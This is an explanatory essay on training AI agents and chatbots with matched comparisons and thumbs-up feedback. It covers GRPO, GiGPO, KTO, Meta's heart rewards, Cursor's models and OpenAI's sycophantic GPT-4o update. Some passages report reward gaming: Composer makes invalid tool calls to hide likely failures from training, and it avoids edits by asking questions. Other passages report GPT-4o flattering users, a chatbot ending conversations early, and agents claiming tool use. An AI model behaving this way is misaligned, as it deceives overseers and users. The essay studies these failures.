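A tool-using agent can often attempt the same task twice, since software can give it the same instructions and tools. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, used this to build Plan-RewardBench, a test of how well AI evaluators can tell a good attempt from a bad one. They ran each task repeatedly with different models and settings, which produced good attempts and natural mistakes. About 70% of the benchmark's attempts came directly from these runs, and the rest had deliberate faults, such as a wrong budget or an invented tool result.

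Both attempts in a pair respond to the same user requests. This keeps them matched, but the requests cannot change in response to what the agent does. The recorded people in DeepMind's simulated house had the same limitation.

A panel of AI judges marked each attempt from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired high-scoring attempts with lower-scoring ones. They discarded cases that remained unclear after further checks. Two people then judged 291 of the 1,171 pairs independently. The table gives their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, along with the highest accuracy that any AI evaluator reached:

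| Kind of task | Pairs | A typical fault | Human agreement | Best evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a plan | 484 | Repeating work already done | 0.71 | 69% to 85%, depending on the plan |
| Recovering from tool errors | 361 | Retrying a failed command unchanged | 0.75 | 75% |
| Having no suitable tool | 275 | Claiming to have used a tool | 0.81 | 76% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | Helping anyway | 0.86 | 85% |

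If each attempt was equally likely to be the better one, an agreement of 0.71 means the two people chose the same attempt about 86% of the time. That is well above the 73% for InstructGPT, but these two people had detailed criteria, and the unclear pairs had already been removed. The 86% measures how often they agreed with each other, not with the AI panel's labels.

Wang, Hu and colleagues do not report how long the judging took, but the lengths allow a rough estimate. An average pair in the hardest group of plans contains about 11,700 tokens (pieces of words), counting the shared tool descriptions once. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it all would take 35 minutes, compared with about 5 minutes for an average pair from the easiest group. A person can skim computer output, but checking whether the agent's final report matches that output may take longer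 than reading it.

No evaluator was good at everything. The best, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 was the best at judging refusals, at 85%, but scored only 46% on the hardest plans. Newer models may well do better. Evaluators favoured agents that called unnecessary tools, and when a user changed a request halfway through, weaker evaluators still rewarded the agent for completing the original plan.

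Accuracy fell with length on one measure but not on another. It was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. However, most pairs are far shorter than that, with an average of about 11,700 tokens even in the hardest group of plans, so the drop probably rests on few examples. Counting turns gives a different picture:

| Turns | AI judges that read both attempts | Reward models that score each attempt alone |
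|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 60% | 57% |
| 6 to 15 | 63% | 58% |
| 16 to 20 | 72% | 65% |
| 21 to 30 | 64% | 58% |
| 31 or more | 66% | 52% |

AI judges were more accurate on the longest attempts than on the shortest. This may be because the tasks with no suitable tool, which were hard to judge, averaged only about two turns. Length clearly reduced the accuracy of the reward models that scored attempts separately, to near chance beyond 30 turns.

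Even a mediocre evaluator can be useful. In a separate test, an agent made four attempts at each task. The first attempts scored 48.7, and always choosing the best of the four would have scored 61.5. Letting Qwen-Plus choose raised the score to 55.1, which is about half of the possible gain.

### Scoring an attempt against its group

Matching starts can matter even when nobody compares anything. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used way to train language models on tasks that software can check, such as whether code passes its tests. The agent makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt's score depends on how it did relative to the others:

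$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Here R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If six succeed, each success scores only 0.58. The group's success rate indicates how hard the task is, so a second network doesn't have to be trained to estimate it.

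This works only if every attempt faces the same difficulty. Suppose half of the attempts at fixing a bug start with the bug partly fixed and succeed 90% of the time, while the others succeed 30% of the time. The mean is 0.6. Before the division, an attempt from the easy start gets +0.3 on average and one from the hard start gets −0.3, although the agent worked equally well in both. The dirty-kitchen problem can therefore arise without a human judge. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts all the attempts in a group from identical states.

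An agent also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same result. An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts will fail all eight in 66% of groups.

### Finding matched steps afterwards

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same score, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt counts as good. One remedy is to copy the environment partway through and try several next actions from there, much as Fürnkranz and colleagues did in their simulators. The number of extra steps grows quickly, however. An attempt at a household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, can take 50 steps. Trying seven alternatives at each step and continuing each one to step 50 would add about 8,900 steps.

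Feng, Xue and colleagues developed GiGPO, a method that uses less computation by looking for matches in the attempts already made. Agents given the same task and starting point often return to the same room or web page. GiGPO groups the actions taken from each repeated state, compares how well the attempts went afterwards, and adds the result to the usual score for the whole attempt.

They illustrate this with a simulated online shop called WebShop. From one page of search results, an agent clicks the wrong product, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the product. Suppose success is worth 1 point, less 5% for each step still to go, and the purchase comes four steps after the wrong click and two after the right one:

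| Action from the search results | Value | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Right product | 0.90 | +0.33 |
| Wrong product | 0.81 | +0.24 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.57 |

Clicking the right product ranks first, as it should, but clicking the wrong one also gets a positive score because that attempt happened to succeed later. Removing the effect of this kind of luck would take more attempts.

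In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states occurred more than once. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised the success rate from 72.8% to 86.1% in ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.4% in WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 12.6 and 9.1 points, respectively. The extra calculations added about half a second to each six-minute training round. *State2State* (2026) describes using GiGPO as one of its training methods.

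Many of the early matches came from agents repeatedly returning to the same states. As the agents improved, large groups became rarer and most groups had six to eight members, which suggests that all eight attempts were passing through the same states. If the attempts also take the same action in those states, there are no different actions to compare.

Matching states is also harder outside a simple simulator. For example, two web pages may differ only in an advertisement. *STAPO* (2026) requires an exact match for structured data but accepts similar descriptions when the state is free text.

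Two different states can also look the same. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent visits a countertop twice with empty hands. By the second visit, it has already found and moved the object it needs, so it is much closer to finishing.

A hypothetical example shows how this misleads training. Suppose attempts succeed 20% of the time from the early visit and 80% from the late one, whatever the agent does next. The agent opens a drawer on three early visits and one late visit, and walks to a shelf on one early visit and three late ones. Opening the drawer then appears to lead to success 35% of the time, and walking to the shelf 65%.

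Zhang and colleagues therefore match steps on both the visible state and the progress made so far. Stricter matching leaves fewer comparisons, so their software tries an exact match first and then a looser one. It requires at least one other attempt to have taken each action and gives less weight to comparisons supported by little evidence.

Average success rose by 0.47 to 1.46 points in four tests and by 3.96 and 5.16 points in two others that used newer models. The smallest gains could be due to chance, since success rates in the test with the 0.47-point gain varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. In WebShop, the software also measured progress with the shop's own scoring program, which a real shop would not provide.

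### What nobody can copy

Coding environments are easy to copy, so an agent can make several attempts from the same starting point. Software can save the files and installed programs, open a copy for each attempt in a sandbox (an isolated environment where the agent's actions cannot affect anything outside), and delete the copies afterwards.

When an agent sends an email outside the sandbox, sending a second version doesn't repeat the situation, because the recipient has already read the first. A real payment can be refunded, but both transactions stay on record. Booking the last seat on a train leaves none for the next attempt. Even an agent that only reads live websites may find different prices an hour later.

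Researchers mostly avoid such tasks or simulate them. WebShop has more than 1.1 million products, but its purchases are simulated. Wang, Hu and colleagues had good ethical reasons to leave out attempts that needed private accounts, but doing so excludes much of what a personal assistant would do with someone's inbox or bank account.

An agent can keep a matched pair by stopping before the irreversible step. For example, it can write two versions of an email and let the user choose which to send. As with Anthropic's pairs of replies, the user judges the versions without knowing how the recipient would respond to either.

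The alternative is to simulate the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes training a model to imitate users and then keeping it fixed while an agent completes a group of conversations with it for each task. GRPO scores these conversations relative to each other. The conversations can still diverge, but the simulated user is the same in every attempt. *DIAL* (2025) stresses that training for long conversations depends heavily on realistic simulators. If the simulated user never objects to receiving an email meant for someone else, an agent can make that mistake in every attempt without being penalized.

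## Feedback from users who see only one answer

Most feedback on a product in use concerns a single answer. A chatbot user presses thumbs-up, a programmer accepts a suggested line of code, or a customer comes back a week later, all without seeing an alternative. According to Lambert, asking whether one response was good or bad is one of the most common ways to collect feedback on models in everyday use.

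Generating a second answer roughly doubles the computation, and the user has to read both. The user's choice may also reveal little, because the two answers can have almost the same content, as in Lambert's own example from ChatGPT. Pictures are quicker to compare, so Midjourney, an image generator, shows several for each request and learns from the one the user picks. Once an agent has acted, there can be no second version to compare. If it has refunded a customer, for example, nobody can observe whether that customer would have come back after getting a replacement instead.

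Developers can learn from single-answer feedback how often people are satisfied with the answers to each kind of request, which they cannot learn from same-prompt comparisons. Single-answer feedback is also plentiful, but whether a user likes an answer depends on the request as well as the answer.

### Easy and hard requests

Suppose a company offers a chatbot in two styles, and people tend to switch to style B when they have a difficult problem. Each style handles 100 requests:

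| Style | Likes on easy requests | Likes on hard requests | Total likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 |
| B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59 |

Style B does better on both kinds of request but gets 21 fewer likes because most of its requests were hard. This is Simpson's paradox, and it would lead a company that looked only at the totals to keep the worse style.

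A matched pair removes the difference in difficulty because both styles answer the same request. If a person's opinion of one answer does not affect their opinion of the other, people will like only B's answer to 30% of hard requests and only A's to 20%. B also leads on easy requests, by 9.5% to 4.5%.

The company could also run an A/B test, which assigns requests to the two styles at random. With equal numbers of easy and hard requests, A would get 65 likes per 100 and B 72.5, and nobody would have to read two answers. GitHub uses such tests for Copilot, its programming assistant. It sends a small share of real requests to the most promising new models and tracks how often programmers accept or hide the suggestions.

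An A/B test shows which of two systems is better overall, but training requires labels that show which individual answers to encourage. Those labels usually come from whatever requests users happened to make.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train a language model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. KTO compares an answer with a reference point, rather than with a rejected answer to the same prompt as DPO does.

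Write r for the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes an answer than the reference model does, and z for the reference point. The loss for one answer is

$$L = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z))] & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r))] & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

where σ is the logistic curve, β controls how quickly it levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good and bad answers. Suppose β and both weights are 1, z is 1 and r is 2. The loss is 0.27 if the user liked the answer and 0.73 if the user disliked it. Training raises the probability of the answer in the first case and lowers it in the second.

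A rating affects the model most when r equals z, and its effect shrinks as r moves away from z in either direction. When r is 5 below z, a like has about a fortieth of its maximum effect. With the Bradley-Terry loss, a surprising answer instead has more effect than an expected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that ignoring extreme cases protects the model from wrong labels, though it may also stop the model from learning difficult but correct ones.

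In theory, z is the average of r over all the answers the trained model might write to the prompt. Calculating this would take too long, so the software uses a shortcut:

1. Take a small batch of prompts and answers.
2. Pair each prompt with the answer to the next prompt in the batch.
3. Average r over these mismatched pairs, and use 0 if the result is negative.

Every example in the batch then has the same reference point, whether the prompt asks for a poem or tax advice. The shortcut is crude, but removing the reference point lowered the trained model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5 to 49.5.

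### How KTO compared with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge, and found that it matched or beat DPO. When the models had no imitation training beforehand, KTO was significantly better than DPO for the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly for the Pythia models. On GSM8K, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5, compared with 40.0 for one trained with DPO.

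However, most of the labels in these tests came from matched pairs, which the researchers split into a good answer and a bad one. In a real product, easy prompts supply most of the likes, but that could not happen here because every prompt supplied one answer of each kind.

The researchers also ran two tests in which they broke up the pairs. In one, they randomly discarded up to 90% of the good answers and gave the rest more weight, and a 7-billion-parameter model still did better with KTO than with DPO. In the other, they kept only one answer per prompt, which halved the data. KTO's GSM8K score fell to 50.0, still 10 points above DPO's. These results show that KTO does not need both answers to a prompt, but because the researchers removed the answers themselves, we can't tell from these tests what happens when users decide which prompts get likes.

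Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback already consists of good and bad marks, especially if one kind is much more common. They expect DPO to work better for preference pairs with few errors or contradictions.

Later results are mixed. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, KTO beat DPO on summaries but not on dialogue. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that KTO produced only about half as much improvement as DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. Both comparisons used models of at most about 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models in current products. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a newer training method, repeats the original claim that KTO matches or exceeds DPO.

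### When likes and dislikes come from different prompts

KTO treats a good mark as a sign that the answer is good for its prompt. The two chatbot styles show how this can go wrong. If every answer without a like counts as bad, style A has 72 good marks and 8 bad ones on easy requests, a margin of 64, while B has 19 and 1, a margin of 18. If training starts from a model that uses both styles equally often, the first step makes it use A more on easy requests, although B is better there. A has the larger margin only because it answered four times as many easy requests.

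The result changes if the labels come from the model being trained. Suppose it already uses A for 80% of easy requests. Any shift between the styles then changes the logarithm of B's probability four times as much as A's. The pull towards A is 64 × 0.2 = 12.8 and the pull towards B is 18 × 0.8 = 14.4, so the first step correctly moves the model towards B. Old feedback on a different system doesn't provide this correction.

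Jung and colleagues studied a related problem. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its likes will come from writing requests and most of its dislikes from coding requests. They began by proving that single-answer labels can stand in for pairs. Let a be the score of a good answer and b the score of a bad one. Then

$$\ln(1 + e^{-a}) + \ln(1 + e^{b}) > \ln(1 + e^{b-a})$$

The loss from judging the two answers separately is always larger than the DPO loss from comparing them, so reducing the first loss also limits the second, even if nobody compared the answers. This works only if the good and bad answers come from the same mix of prompts.

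They reweight the disliked answers so that the mix of prompts in the disliked set resembles the mix in the liked set. A small classifier estimates the chance p that a prompt came from the liked set, and each dislike gets a weight of p/(1 − p). If p is 80% for a writing request and 20% for a coding request, a dislike gets a weight of 4 on the writing request and 0.25 on the coding request.

To test this, the researchers took good answers from one kind of task and bad answers from another, and varied the share of prompts that had both good and bad answers. When only a quarter of prompts had both, KTO made a 1.6-billion-parameter model worse at the task that supplied the bad answers than it had been before training. The reweighted method still improved the model. In a simulation of product feedback, where an answer got a thumbs-up only if its helpfulness score was 5, KTO failed to improve the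 same model on two of three datasets.

Reweighting corrects for which prompts get likes, but not for which users give feedback. If annoyed users press thumbs-down more readily than satisfied users press thumbs-up, the labels will still misrepresent how users overall feel about the answers.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot on the heart emoji that users can add to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. They collected a million examples, chosen so that 10% had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. Answers without a heart counted as negative examples, though most users who gave no heart probably had no complaint.

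Users give hearts more often in some kinds of conversation, especially those about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. This had a limited effect on training because the chatbot learned from the highest-scoring of four answers it wrote to each prompt, and a popular topic raised the scores of all four.

Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. All three were also trained on rewards for helpfulness and safety.

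| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%.

Goodbyes increased because people often add a heart as they leave a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, so the reward model learned to score farewells highly, and the chatbot began ending conversations too soon. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

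A matched pair would probably have helped here, because few people who have just said hello would choose a farewell over an offer of help. Single-answer labels did not separate the effect of the word "bye" from that of reaching the end of a pleasant conversation. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding an answer for being likely to receive a heart only when it also scores well for helpfulness.

### Accepted and rejected code

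Cursor, a code editor, trains its Tab model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model predicts what a programmer will do next and handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They give a simplified version of the reward:

- 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts;
- −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects;
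- 0 for showing nothing.

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Programmers don't have to compare two suggestions. The model chooses partly at random, so it tries different suggestions in similar situations, and the advantage of an easy situation averages out over many requests. This averaging works only for suggestions from the version being trained, so Cursor keeps releasing new versions to users. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

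The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed if the number of requests stayed the same. If programmers had previously accepted 25 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 25 out of 79, and reject 54 instead of 75. They would be interrupted less, which was Cursor's aim, but the higher acceptance rate does not show that the model got better at hard predictions, because a model, like style A, can look better by handling fewer hard cases.

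Cursor had a worse form of this problem with Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes training Composer on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

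Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. In A/B tests, the training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction 3.13% less common. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these small changes.

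Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, so checking whether the code stays in place is more informative than counting acceptances alone. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and that programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and also supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

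OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company called this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

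The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early view was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a test of the thumbs reward on its own, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally had good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

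The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. In its earlier statement, it said it would change how it uses feedback, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

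Matched pairs might not have prevented any of this. OpenAI's A/B tests measure side-by-side preferences, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and usage patterns, and the overall results still favoured the update. OpenAI did not publish separate figures for each measure. Lambert lists sycophancy among the known biases of preference data and attributes it to human tendencies that labelling instructions often don't cover.

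Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels only what the answers have in common, so it doesn't cancel flattery that appears in just one of them. Suppose a blunt answer is better by half a point, but flattery adds a full point to the other answer in the judge's eyes. The flattering answer is then ahead by half a point and wins 62% of the time. Collecting more pairs would only measure that preference more precisely.

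Changing who judges the answers might help more. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether someone other than the prompt's writer should compare the answers. An outsider has less reason to enjoy praise meant for the user, but may not know whether the advice suited the user's situation. A live conversation also cannot easily stop after every message for someone else to choose the reply.
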